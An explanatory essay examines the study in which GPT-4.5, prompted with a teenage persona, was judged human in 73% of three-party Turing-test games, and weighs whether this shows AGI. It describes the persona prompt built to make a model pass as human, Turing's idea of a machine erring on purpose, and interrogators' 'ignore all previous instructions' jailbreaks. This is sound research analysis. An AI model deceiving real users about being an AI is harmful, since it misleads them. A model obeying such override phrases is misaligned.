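# GPT-4.5's 73 percent Turing-test result as evidence that AGI has arrived

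## The Turing test, general intelligence and the claim that links them

In the Turing test, a person questions hidden partners by text and tries to tell a machine from a human. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 to address the question of whether machines can think. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported that people who chatted for about five minutes with a real person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, side by side, picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. Eleven months later, four other academics opened a commentary in *Nature* with that figure and argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with broad cognitive ability at about human level, already exists.

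The 73 percent figure measures how often people guessed, after a short chat, that GPT-4.5 was the human. The claim that AGI has arrived is much broader, because it concerns what a machine can do across most of the range of human thought. Whether the figure supports that claim depends a good deal on what Turing's test was for.

### Turing's imitation game

Turing (1950) began *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" Answering it would require defining "machine" and "think". If the definitions followed ordinary usage, he thought, the answer would have to come from something like a Gallup poll, which he called absurd. He instead described a game and asked how well a machine could play it.

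Turing's game begins with a man and a woman hidden from an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Their answers are typed so that the interrogator can't judge by their voices. Then a machine takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before. Later in the paper he gave the woman's role to a man, and the game has usually been read since then as a contest between a machine and a human who both claim to be the human. Turing called the hidden players "witnesses", and researchers still use the word.

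Turing restricted the game to text to separate physical from intellectual capacities sharply, so that a machine would not be marked down for its looks. He left the subject matter open, and thought questions and answers could bring in "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". His sample questions give an idea of what he expected. The witness declines to write a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, saying it never could write poetry. Asked to add 34957 to 70764, it pauses for half a minute and answers 105621. Given a simple chess position, it finds a checkmate with the rook after fifteen seconds.

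The sum is wrong by 100. Turing did not comment on the error, but he later addressed the objection that an interrogator could identify a machine by its accuracy at arithmetic. He replied that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose. Deception was therefore part of the game from the start, because a good player had to be able to add and to hide how well it could do so.

Turing also expected interrogators to ask follow-up questions. In one imagined exchange, the interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well in the line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The witness replies that it wouldn't scan. The interrogator then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the witness objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing likened this to an oral examination, which examiners use to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt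 it "parrot fashion".

Turing granted that a machine might do badly at the game because it thinks very differently from a person, so failure proves little. According to the philosopher Diane Proudfoot in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Turing's position is that doing well is sufficient for thinking but not necessary, and so does not define it. Anyone who infers from GPT-4.5's success that it is intelligent is at least reasoning in the direction Turing allowed.

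### The 70 percent forecast

Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. Many people have since read this prediction as a pass mark, so that a machine passes if it fools interrogators at least 30% of the time. On that reading, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, "passed" in 2014 by fooling 33% of its judges.

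Turing's 70% figure is part of a prediction, and it is a mistake to read it as the test's pass mark. He was stating his own belief about where computing would stand around the year 2000, and he included an estimate of the storage the machines would need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* treats the percentage and the time limit as fixed in the prediction but adjustable in the test. At 70%, interrogators would still identify the machine in seven games out of ten, far more often than by guessing, so it would be odd to call it indistinguishable from a person.

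In a 1952 BBC radio discussion, Turing said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, as Proudfoot recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. If the 70% figure from 1950 had been his pass mark, he would have predicted a pass by about 2000 and then, two years later, ruled one out before 2052. He may have grown more cautious in between, but a simpler explanation is that the 1950 figure was a milestone on the way to passing.

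Turing comes closest to setting a pass mark in his paper when he asks whether the interrogator goes wrong as often with the machine as with a man pretending to be a woman. This gives no fixed number, since someone would have to run the man-and-woman game to find out how often the men succeed. Proudfoot points out that Turing also didn't specify how long a game should last or how many games a machine should play. Later researchers have had to set these terms themselves, and many chose a pass mark of 50% because of the test's format.

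### Three-party and two-party tests

In a three-party test, the interrogator talks to one human and one machine at the same time and then decides which one is human. The machine's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picks the machine. An interrogator who guesses at random will pick the machine half the time. General suspicion of bots doesn't change this baseline, because the interrogator still has to choose one of the two. A win rate clearly below 50% means that interrogators, taken together, can identify the machine to some degree. A rate of 50% means they do no better than guessing, and a rate well above 50% means something about the machine's messages leads them to pick it over the human.

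In the simpler two-party test, the interrogator talks to a single partner and says whether it is human or machine. Turing described a version of this in the 1952 broadcast, in which each member of a jury questions one hidden player. He saw a risk that jurors who feared the embarrassment of being fooled might answer "machine" every time without proper thought.

A 50% score means less in the two-party format, where every score depends on how ready people are to say "human". In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), each interrogator talked to one witness for five minutes. Interrogators judged GPT-4, a predecessor of GPT-4.5, to be human 54% of the time and real people to be human 67% of the time. GPT-4 therefore scored above 50% but 13 points below the humans.

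GPT-4.5's 73% result comes from a three-party Turing test, in which every vote for the machine is a vote against a particular person, so the result shows how the machine did relative to people. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) gives two reasons to think this format is harder for the machine than a two-party test. The interrogator can compare the machine directly with a real person rather than an imagined one, and knows that exactly one of the two is a machine.

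### Language models, prompts and AGI

GPT-4.5 is a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from large amounts of text to generate text that fits what came before. Its output depends heavily on its prompt, the written instructions that the people running it place before the conversation. It generates each message from the prompt and everything both sides have written so far.

GPT-4.5's result depended on which of two prompts Jones and Bergen gave it. With a persona prompt, which told it to act as a particular introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games. With a shorter no-persona prompt, which told it to pass as human and gave it some context but no character to play, it won 36%. The confusion over Turing's forecast therefore matters in practice, because 36% is a pass if the mark is 30% but a failure if the mark is the chance level of 50%.

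AGI is harder to define. The term roughly means a machine with broad abilities like a person's, unlike a chess program, which does only one thing. Beyond that there is no agreed definition, as *Pathways to AGI* (2026) states. The Nature commentary starts from a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, uses the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. A machine might meet one of these standards and miss the other. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that a definition is contested if it can give both "yes" and "no" for the same system, depending on how it is applied, and that more evidence about capabilities will not settle the question. Sarma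 and colleagues find that differing definitions explain much of the disagreement about AGI, but that plenty remains once the definition is fixed.

### The steps from 73 percent to AGI

Laid out in full, the inference from the experiment to the arrival of AGI goes like this:

1. In a three-party test, people could not pick out the human when GPT-4.5 was the other witness.
2. So GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test.
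3. So GPT-4.5 has the ability that Turing had in mind.
4. So AGI exists.

Someone can accept the first step of this argument and reject any later one. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, sorts existing opinions in much this way. Some people think that LLMs have passed the Turing test and are therefore intelligent, some think they have passed but are not intelligent, and others deny that they have passed.

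The 73 percent result counts as a pass only if the experiment was a fair instance of the Turing test. Turing left the length of the game and the choice of interrogators open enough that people can disagree in good faith about whether it was. Before the GPT-4.5 result, Proudfoot held that no reported test had yet met Turing's specifications.

Passing the test also may not show the ability Turing had in mind. He pictured interrogators who asked about sonnets, sums and chess and then pressed on the answers. If the interrogators in 2025 asked about other things, GPT-4.5 may have shown a different ability. An older worry is that a machine could produce all the right answers without thinking.

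The last step of the argument moves from thinking to AGI. Turing wrote about whether machines can think, and he never used the term AGI. In a comment under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran noted that even the word "intelligence" occurs only once in Turing's paper after the title. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post on the commentary, criticizes the commentary for a related shift from "general intelligence" to "Artificial General Intelligence". Thinking, general intelligence and AGI may be close enough for the argument to work, but someone has to show that they are.

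In fairness, neither group of authors rests everything on this chain. Jones and Bergen stop well short of its end, and say that their results raise questions about how good a measure of intelligence the test is. The commentary's authors, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, treat the Turing test as the lowest of several tiers of evidence, according to an account by Erika Johnson of UC San Diego. Their conclusion could survive the failure of the chain if the other tiers hold up. (Leon Bergen, a linguist and computer scientist, is a different person from Benjamin Bergen, who ran the experiment with Jones.)

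The commentary appeared between two versions of the study. Jones and Bergen released their preprint, with the 73% figure, in March 2025. Nature published the commentary in February 2026. Jones and Bergen's peer-reviewed paper, which keeps the 73% figure and adds an experiment with longer conversations, appeared in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, on 19 May 2026.

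## How the experiment was run and what it found

The 73 percent figure combines the results of two studies that Jones and Bergen ran at the University of California San Diego, both with a five-minute limit on each game. In the first, 126 psychology undergraduates, on average about 21 years old, took part for course credit. After analysing those results, Jones and Bergen repeated the study with 158 people, on average 39 years old, from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They adjusted the machines' prompts slightly to suit the new group and kept everything else the same.

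The researchers preregistered both studies, putting their hypotheses on public record before collecting the data. This matters more for a Turing test than for most experiments because researchers could otherwise choose among many models, prompts and pass marks after seeing the results. In an earlier study, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) let visitors to a public website talk to 45 combinations of model, prompt and settings. Interrogators judged the least convincing combination to be human about 5% of the time and the most convincing 50% of the time. Jones and Bergen called the outcome ambiguous because it was a pass by some standards and a failure by others, and said that next time they would register the systems and criteria in advance.

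### What happened in a game

At the start of each round, participants entered an online lobby, where the software matched them in pairs. One became the interrogator and the other the human witness, and the software then chose a machine as the second witness. The interrogator chatted with each witness in a separate window, with the two windows side by side and styled like a messaging app. Neither witness could see the other's conversation. The interrogator wrote first in both windows, and no message could exceed 300 characters.

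Interrogators had to say which witness was the human when the five minutes ran out, or earlier if they felt ready. They marked their confidence on a slider, with certainty about one witness at each end and a total guess in the middle, and typed a reason for their choice. They did not learn whether they had been right.

The conversations were short, with a median of eight messages, roughly four in each direction, and a median game length of 4.2 minutes. Turing's imagined exchange about the summer's day is also eight messages long. An interrogator had room to press a witness on one subject, but not on several.

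Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as witness, in random order. A full schedule would have produced 504 games among the undergraduates and 632 on Prolific. After exclusions, Jones and Bergen had 447 and 576, or 1,023 in all, about a tenth fewer than the full schedule. (Their text gives 445 for the undergraduates, but their results table adds up to 447, which matches the total.) In their two-party study of 2024, they had excluded people who had used the test website before and games that ended before the witness had sent a message. They again asked participants about earlier use of the website in the new studies' exit survey.

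### The machine witnesses

GPT-4.5 was one of three LLMs in the experiment. The others were LLaMa-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that served as a baseline. Jones and Bergen ran GPT-4.5 and LLaMa with both the persona prompt and the no-persona prompt, and GPT-4o with only the no-persona prompt, for a total of five LLM witnesses.

The sixth was ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that doesn't use a language model. It looks for patterns in what the user types and fills in a ready-made template, like a psychotherapist who turns a patient's remarks back into questions. Jones and Bergen included it to check that interrogators could spot a weak machine.

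Even the no-persona prompt gave the models a fair amount of help. It contained the instructions that human participants had read, a description of the interface, and news from after the models' training. The researchers also added information about current psychology courses to the undergraduates' version and about payment to the Prolific version, since real participants would know these things. The persona prompt contained all this plus a description of the character.

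Jones and Bergen chose the models and the persona after an exploratory study of seven LLMs and five prompts, in which GPT-4.5, LLaMa and this persona did best. The 73 percent therefore describes a strong model with a prompt selected for its success, rather than a typical chatbot. But the figure comes from new games, so the selection did not inflate it in the way that reporting the best score from the exploratory study would have. Entering the best candidate is also reasonable if the question is whether a machine can pass.

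For the main studies, the researchers sorted the six witnesses into four groups: ELIZA and GPT-4o; the two no-persona witnesses; LLaMa with the persona; and GPT-4.5 with the persona. In their four rounds as interrogator, participants met one machine from each group. No interrogator therefore judged GPT-4.5 with the persona more than once, so a few unusually gullible people could not have produced its score by voting for it repeatedly. Each persona witness had a group to itself, so it played about twice as many games as each of the others.

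### The typing delay

An LLM can produce a reply in a second or two, which would give it away at once. The software therefore held back each machine's message for a time that depended on its length. Jones and Bergen had used the same formula in their two-party study:

delay in seconds = 1 + N(0.3, 0.03) × *c* + N(0.03, 0.003) × *p* + Γ(2.5, 0.25)

Here *c* is the number of characters in the machine's reply and *p* is the number in the message before it. N(0.3, 0.03) is a random draw from a normal distribution, usually close to 0.3. The term with *c* imitates typing at about 200 characters, or 40 words, a minute, and the term with *p* imitates reading. The last term imitates thinking with a random draw from a gamma distribution, which gives mostly short pauses and occasionally a long one.

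If the interrogator asks a question of 50 characters and the machine answers in 30, the fixed second, 9 seconds of typing and 1.5 seconds of reading add up to 11.5 seconds. The thinking time added to this depends on how one reads the notation for the gamma distribution. If 0.25 is the scale, the pause averages about 0.6 seconds and the answer arrives after roughly 12 seconds. If it is the rate, the pause averages 10 seconds and the answer takes more than 20. Either way, a reply of the full 300 characters would take over a minute and a half.

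There is some evidence that delays of this kind work. In the 2023 experiment, which used a simpler version of the formula, Jones and Bergen found that interrogators cited slow replies as a reason for a "human" verdict about as often when judging machines as when judging people.

### The results

The table gives each machine's win rate, with its wins and number of games in brackets. The pooled figures in the last column combine the games from both studies.

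| Machine witness | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69.2% (74 of 107) | 75.5% (111 of 147) | 72.8% (185 of 254) |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45.4% (49 of 108) | 64.7% (90 of 139) | 56.3% (139 of 247) |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26.4% (14 of 53) | 47.1% (33 of 70) | 38.2% (47 of 123) |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 27.7% (18 of 65) | 42.1% (32 of 76) | 35.5% (50 of 141) |
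| ELIZA | 18.3% (11 of 60) | 27.4% (20 of 73) | 23.3% (31 of 133) |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 16.7% (9 of 54) | 25.4% (18 of 71) | 21.6% (27 of 125) |
| All games | 39.1% (175 of 447) | 52.8% (304 of 576) | 46.8% (479 of 1,023) |

GPT-4.5 won 185 of 254 games, or 72.8%. The standard error is the square root of 0.728 × 0.272 / 254, or about 2.8 percentage points, so the usual 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, runs from about 67% to 78%. This calculation treats the games as independent, which isn't quite right, because the same person could be the human witness in more than one game. The true range is probably a little wider, but it would have to be several times wider to reach 50%.

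GPT-4.5 with the persona also did well in both groups. Its win rate was six points higher on Prolific than among the undergraduates, a gap that chance could easily produce in samples this small. LLaMa's pooled win rate of 56% is close to a tie with humans, but it averages 45% in one group and 65% in the other, and a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

All six machines did worse against the undergraduates than against the Prolific participants. Over all games, the undergraduates picked the right witness 61% of the time and the Prolific participants 47%. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students had more in common with the human witnesses and could ask about the latest slang or where to eat on campus. If so, a model's win rate depends partly on which people take part in the test.

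The two rows for GPT-4.5 differ by 37 points. The software assigned machines to games at random, so the prompt is the only systematic difference between them. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, in either group. This is partly because the samples were small. In the pooled data, the gap between GPT-4.5's 35.5% and ELIZA's 23.3% is larger than chance would usually produce, though it is still smaller than the gap between GPT-4.5 with and without the persona.

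### "More often than actual humans"

When the preprint came out, Jones wrote on X that people had judged GPT-4.5 to be human "significantly *more* often than actual humans", as Live Science reported. Johnson repeats the comparison in her article on the *Nature* commentary. The "actual humans" were the other witnesses in the same 254 games, not a separate group who took the test. Interrogators picked them 69 times, or 27% of the time, which is the remainder after GPT-4.5's 73%, so the comparison is true but adds nothing to that figure.

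The human witnesses' 27% win rate applies only to their games against GPT-4.5. They won 77% of their games against ELIZA and 53% of all 1,023 games. In the two-party study of 2024, people passed as human 67% of the time. A person who loses to GPT-4.5 in a side-by-side comparison might have seemed perfectly human without a rival. UC San Diego's own account of the study, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, has the more careful wording: interrogators selected GPT-4.5 significantly more often than they selected the real participant.

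Each vote compares the two witnesses, so the human's performance matters as much as the machine's. In 2024, Jones and Bergen gave this as a reason to prefer the two-party format, which "eliminates the confound of the third player's humanlikeness". A bored or terse human witness makes the machine more likely to win. Nobody can tell from a 73% win rate alone how much is due to a good machine and how much to lacklustre people.

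### Why a pass depends on ELIZA

Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing unless its win rate was below the chance level of 50% by a statistically significant margin. They registered the prediction that interrogators would do no better than guessing against the persona witnesses.

This rule is awkward because the machine passes when a significance test shows no significant difference. That can happen because there is no difference or because the experiment was too small or too carelessly run to detect one. A machine that won three games out of ten would pass, since a fair coin gives three heads or fewer in ten tosses about 17% of the time. Any machine would also pass if the interrogators weren't paying attention.

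The experiment included ELIZA to check that interrogators could tell a machine from a person. If they could not detect even ELIZA, the other results would be worthless. ELIZA's win rate was significantly below 50% in both groups, so they could detect it. Jones and Bergen accept that a machine has passed only if interrogators in the same experiment can detect ELIZA but not that machine.

ELIZA's win rate was more than 20 points below 50% in both groups, so the ELIZA check shows that the experiment could detect a large difference, but is little evidence that it could detect a small one. For example, GPT-4.5 without the persona won 42.1% of its 76 games on Prolific. This was not significantly below 50% (P = 0.09), so under the rule it counted as indistinguishable from a person there. If it had won at the same rate over the 147 games that the persona version played, the result would have been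 significant (P = 0.03) and GPT-4.5 would have failed.

None of this affects the result for GPT-4.5 with the persona. An experiment that is too small may fail to detect that a win rate is slightly below 50%, but that wouldn't explain a measured rate of 73%.

### Were the interrogators trying?

Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, three computer scientists at Ariel University in Israel, argue in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) that a set-up in which nearly a quarter of interrogators mistake ELIZA for a person is "problematic and unrepresentative". They also object that participants took no quiz to check that they had understood the task and earned no bonus for a correct verdict. Participants read the instructions for both roles together, which may have confused some of them. Interrogators also seem to have got worse at the task as they went on, whereas accuracy rose with practice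 in the 2023 experiment. Rahimov and colleagues find this decline very odd for a well-run Turing test.

Some interrogators were surely careless, but guessing pulls every win rate towards 50%, so if many of them guessed, 73% understates how strongly attentive interrogators preferred GPT-4.5. In the worst case, every vote for ELIZA came from someone who was guessing. Guessers pick the machine half the time, so ELIZA's 23% win rate would mean that about 47% of interrogators were guessing. If the same share guessed when facing GPT-4.5, they would account for about 23 points of its 73% win rate. The other 50 points would have to come from the 53% who were attentive, and they would have had to choose GPT-4.5 more than nine times out of ten.

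It is also unlikely that the people who picked ELIZA as the human were all careless. Jones and Bergen looked at the reasons they gave and found that many had thought about the choice. They picked ELIZA because it did not behave as they expected an AI to. One wrote that an AI wouldn't be so rude.

The calculation does not rule out that interrogators paid attention to the wrong things. With money at stake, interrogators might have asked harder questions, and human witnesses might have tried harder to prove they were human. Jones and Bergen list incentives among the things that future studies should vary. The decline over time is a weaker objection than it looks. The number of games an interrogator had played made a significant difference only on Prolific. Rahimov and colleagues suggest that someone who catches one machine will then look for the same habits in the next, which may be a different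 model. But these interrogators never found out whether they had caught a machine, so they had little basis for any lesson, right or wrong.

### The significance tests

The statistical tests can be checked by hand. For GPT-4.5 with the persona among the undergraduates, the natural logarithm of wins divided by losses is ln(74/33), or 0.81. It would be zero on average if the true win rate were 50%. Its standard error is the square root of 1/74 + 1/33, or 0.21. Dividing 0.81 by 0.21 gives a *z* score of 3.86, so the result is nearly four standard errors above what guessing would produce. The same calculation gives 5.87 for Prolific. Both scores match the values that Jones and Bergen report.

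They then had to allow for running more than one test. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, makes the threshold for significance stricter as the number of tests grows. With two tests, each needs a P value below 0.025 instead of 0.05 to count as significant. This protects against declaring a difference that isn't there. But in a Turing test the machine passes when there is no significant difference, so a stricter threshold would make passing easier.

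Jones and Bergen therefore used a reverse-Bonferroni correction, which loosens the significance threshold. *Reversing Bonferroni* (2021) proposes this for a related problem. When a study's conclusion depends on several results all being significant, the ordinary threshold leaves too little chance of confirming a true effect. The paper recommends the method only for preregistered analyses, since researchers could otherwise use it whenever a result fell just short. In the GPT-4.5 studies the correction halves the P values, apparently because there were two persona witnesses, which has the same effect as raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.10. This makes it harder for the machine to pass, because it is easier to conclude that interrogators identified it.

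The correction makes no difference for GPT-4.5 with the persona. When the win rate is well above 50%, a test for a win rate below 50% gives a P value close to 1. Half of that is 0.50, the value Jones and Bergen report for both groups.

LLaMa won 49 of its 108 games among the undergraduates. The correction lowers its P value from 0.17 to 0.08, so LLaMa still passes, but narrowly. With 47 wins, the corrected value would have been below 0.05 and LLaMa would have failed in that group.

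The correction would also have changed a verdict if Jones and Bergen had applied it to the no-persona witnesses. GPT-4.5's uncorrected P value on Prolific was 0.09, and halving it gives about 0.04, which would be a failure. Among the undergraduates, GPT-4.5 without the persona was significantly below 50% even without the correction. It therefore fails in both groups by the standard used for the persona witnesses. Jones and Bergen similarly conclude that these systems did not robustly pass without the persona.

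They also registered a stronger hypothesis, that the persona witnesses would win significantly *more* than half their games. They know of nobody who has made this a condition of passing. It is a better standard because the machine passes only if the experiment finds a significant effect, so a small or careless experiment makes passing harder. GPT-4.5 with the persona met this standard in both groups (P < 0.001 each time). LLaMa with the persona met it on Prolific but not among the undergraduates. Meeting this standard is the best statistical reason to take GPT-4.5's result seriously, since it does not depend on the comparison with ELIZA or on any argument from a lack of evidence.

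### Other pass marks

Researchers still use the 30% mark, which comes from reading Turing's forecast as a rule. *Assessing LLMs in Art Contexts* (2025), for example, asked visitors at a science festival to distinguish AI-written art criticism from criticism written by people. They were right 51.4% of the time, which the study says comfortably meets "Turing's original benchmark of 30%". Rahimov and colleagues mention another common, slightly higher bar, under which a machine passes if no more than two-thirds of interrogators identify it, meaning a win rate of at least 33%.

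On the pooled figures, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa pass at either mark even without the persona, while ELIZA and GPT-4o fail. ELIZA came close on Prolific, though, winning 20 of 73 games. With two more wins, this roughly sixty-year-old pattern-matching program would have exceeded 30% and passed the Turing test. Whatever Turing meant by his forecast, a standard that ELIZA can nearly meet is too low to be much evidence of machine intelligence.

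A stricter standard is that a machine should pass as human as often as people do. Jones and Bergen considered this in 2023, when people scored 66% and the best version of GPT-4 scored 50%. They thought it might be unfair to the machine, which has to deceive while the human only has to be honest. In a three-party test, every vote goes to either the machine or the person, so the machine matches the person when it gets 50%. This is an advantage of the format, because nobody has to choose between human parity and the 50% mark.

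The 50% mark can also serve as an upper limit. Rahimov and colleagues argue that, by the logic of the test, a machine should never outperform people, and that a human score below 50% is a sign that something went wrong with the experiment. They make this argument about the two-party study of 2024, where it fails because people scored higher than GPT-4. It is stronger against GPT-4.5's 73% result. A perfect imitation of a human would win half its games. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 in 73% of them, and reversing their verdicts would have identified the human just as often, so they must have noticed some difference between the two, even though they drew the wrong conclusion from it.

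Jones and Bergen accept that a win rate above 50% might, in one sense, count as failing a test of indistinguishability. They reply that people differ from one another too. If the same two people were the witnesses in many games, one might well win most of them because of their personality or writing style, and nobody would conclude that the winner was not human or that the experiment was broken. This seems right as a defense of the design, but "indistinguishable" is still the wrong word for GPT-4.5 with the persona, because interrogators could tell the two witnesses apart well enough to usually pick the machine as the human.

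## Why GPT-4.5 was picked more often than real people

Interrogators judged GPT-4.5, rather than the real person, to be the human in 73% of games. They did so partly because the prompt gave the model a character to play, and partly because of their own ideas about how people and chatbots write.

### The persona prompt

The prompt casts the model as a 19-year-old who likes video games and internet culture and is a bit nerdy and introverted. The character is "very chill", doesn't try hard to convince anyone that it is human, and doesn't know much about the world or pretend to. The model must never end a sentence with a full stop and must leave the apostrophe out of words like "don't". Most replies should be under five words. It should use slang such as "fr" (for real) and "ngl" (not gonna lie) sparingly, and ask some of the interrogator's questions back, but not all.

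Most of these instructions suppress habits that people associate with chatbots, such as long answers or tidy punctuation. Turing foresaw that a machine could give itself away by being too good at arithmetic, and the line about knowledge addresses that problem. A teenager who doesn't claim to know much can shrug off a hard question, and an introvert can answer in three words without seeming evasive. Short replies also leave little to inspect. Games had about four messages in each direction, so a witness that kept to five words a message would have written about twenty words in total. Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026) reanalysed the released transcripts in *HAL* and excluded every game in which either conversation had fewer than 50 words, which removed half the games.

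But the last part of the prompt, which was the same for every LLM witness, also told the models to keep most messages very short, under 30 characters. It gave them a common American first name, a city, the local time, recent headlines and the top songs in the charts, and told them to make an educated guess about the weather. GPT-4.5 had all this when it won 36% of its games without the persona. The rise to 73% must therefore come from the character, the careless typing, the permission not to know things, or some mixture of these.

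Jones and Bergen leave to future work the question of which features of the prompt matter. One way to find out would be to add them one at a time, as *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025) does for replies on social media. It starts with a bare request, then adds a description of the user, then ten of the user's earlier replies, then further context and training. It measures the remaining difference between AI and human replies with a classifier instead of human interrogators.

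*The Transformer Revolution, Part 1* (2026) suggests an explanation based on how transformers, the networks behind modern LLMs, process a prompt. Training fixes most of the numbers a transformer calculates with, but it computes others from the text it is given. By the paper's count, a prompt of 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) makes GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, generate about 944 million such numbers, equal to roughly half a percent of the fixed ones. Changing the prompt changes these numbers and the processing of everything that follows, which makes it less surprising that a short passage can have a large effect. The paper puts the difference between the two prompts at 166 words, excluding the long section they shared. But this mechanism can't explain why this particular character worked, because it would also operate with a prompt that made the model less convincing. The paper offers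 it only as a viable framework.

### What interrogators asked

Jones and Bergen wrote categories for the interrogators' approaches and had GPT-4o sort the games into them. A single game could fall into several categories. In earlier studies, GPT-4o's labels had matched human raters' labels about as well as the raters' labels matched one another.

| Approach | Share of games | Examples |
|---|---|---|
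| Small talk | 61% | The witness's day, job or home town |
| Social and emotional questions | 50% | Opinions, feelings, jokes, human experiences |
| Asking directly | 19% | "Are you a bot?" |
| Situational awareness | 13% | The weather, the time, the game's interface |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 12% | News, general knowledge, logic, sums |

Turing's imagined interrogator, who posed a chess problem and asked follow-up questions about a sonnet, belongs in the bottom row. The 12% figure overstates how often anyone asked questions like his, because the category also includes questions about current events, and the prompt had supplied the answers to those.

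The approaches associated with the most accurate verdicts were rare and had little to do with ordinary conversation. Some interrogators typed nonsense or hit random keys to see what the witness would do. Others tried a "jailbreak", a message such as "ignore all previous instructions" meant to make a model abandon its prompt. Jones and Bergen say they can't tell whether these interrogators succeeded because their messages were unlike the conversations the model had learned from, or because they were better at the game.

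Questions about the weather and about human experience were among the least useful for telling the models from people. People have written a great deal about what it feels like to be in love, for example, and LLMs learn from what people have written. A model can't observe the weather, but it can still say that it's a bit cold, and the models knew which city they were supposed to be in.

The undergraduates asked more about logic and mathematics, while the Prolific participants more often asked about emotions or tried to get the witness to say something taboo. But the undergraduates were more accurate with all but one of the approaches, so the choice of questions explains little of why they did better overall. Their knowledge of their fellow students may have mattered more.

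### The reasons interrogators gave

Interrogators most often cited the witness's style, such as a typo or a casual turn of phrase, which made up 27% of the reasons they gave for their choices. Another 23% concerned the flow of the conversation, such as whether a witness dodged questions. Many interrogators offered only a gut feeling. Knowledge and reasoning came up much less often.

These explanations are weak evidence about causes, since people don't always know why they formed an impression. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) takes similar self-reports from the 2023 experiment to suggest, but not establish, that style was decisive. Hasan and colleagues considered using the interrogators' explanations to work out what makes a conversation seem human, but found that the explanations were very often wrong.

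Two kinds of reason tended to go with correct verdicts. One was how a witness handled questions. For example, one interrogator complained that a witness "always asks question back". The persona prompt told the model to ask questions back, so an instruction meant to make it convincing may have helped attentive interrogators identify it as an AI.

Interrogators were also usually right when they judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something "that any AI should know." This seems to conflict with the explanation Benjamin Bergen gave UC San Diego, that the models won by making mistakes as a human would. If they had won mainly by feigning ignorance, ignorance should have been a poor guide to who was human. But the pattern covers all the machines together, including several that weren't told to seem ignorant, so it may not hold for GPT-4.5 with the persona.

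### Some games that interrogators got wrong

The preprint shows four games, and the interrogator chose the machine in all of them. The games make the percentages easier to picture, but they are not a representative sample.

In one game on Prolific, the interrogator faced GPT-4.5 with the persona and a real person, and was 87% confident that GPT-4.5 was the human. The interrogator explained that GPT-4.5 had "human vibes" and the real person had "human imitation vibes", without citing any fact or answer. In another game, an interrogator chose GPT-4.5 *without* the persona at 80% confidence, calling it a hard guess but saying that something in the way GPT-4.5 answered felt genuine.

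A third interrogator, again 87% confident, chose ELIZA over a person and wrote, "I hope a real human wouldn't be this hostile." The remark apparently refers to the person, who was more hostile than the interrogator expected a human to be.

Jones and Bergen give four more games that ELIZA won, with the interrogators' reasons. One interrogator was 100% certain that ELIZA was human, taking it for a "typical confused person" with no idea what to talk about. Another was 99% certain because the two of them had disagreed about which one was the interrogator, which this person thought showed "a sense of reasoning". ELIZA replies largely with questions, so it would easily seem to be claiming that role. A third interrogator, only 26% confident, noticed that the other witness was trying to help and ELIZA wasn't, and thought an AI doesn't know how to be unhelpful.

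By 2025, most people's idea of an AI came from assistants like ChatGPT, which are helpful, polite and fluent. ELIZA won some of its games because it was so unlike these assistants that interrogators concluded it wasn't one. In 1966, its evasive answers might have looked mechanical. GPT-4.5 with the persona had the same advantage because it was terse and not especially helpful, and it could also hold a conversation.

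### Can a machine be more convincing than a person?

A perfect imitator would score 50%, so by the reasoning of Rahimov and colleagues, a higher score means that someone ran the test badly. That can be true of GPT-4.5's 73% only if a fault in the test could have produced it.

Inattentive interrogators can't explain GPT-4.5's 73% score, because guessing pulls the score towards 50%. There is also no good evidence for Rahimov and colleagues' view that interrogators got worse with practice. Jones and Bergen describe the only significant trend, on Prolific, as an improvement. A flaw in the test would have to favour the machine to explain the result, and the most likely one is that the human witnesses were dull. They earned nothing extra for convincing interrogators that they were human.

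A rough calculation shows that unmotivated humans could account for GPT-4.5's whole excess over 50%. GPT-4.5 with the persona won 185 games and lost 69, odds of about 2.7 to 1. Suppose that better-motivated people would have cut every machine's odds by that same factor, bringing GPT-4.5 with the persona down to 50%. GPT-4.5 without the persona would then have fallen from 36% to about 17%, and ELIZA from 23% to about 10%. None of these figures is absurd. Low motivation couldn't account for the effect of the persona, though, because people from the same two groups played against both versions.

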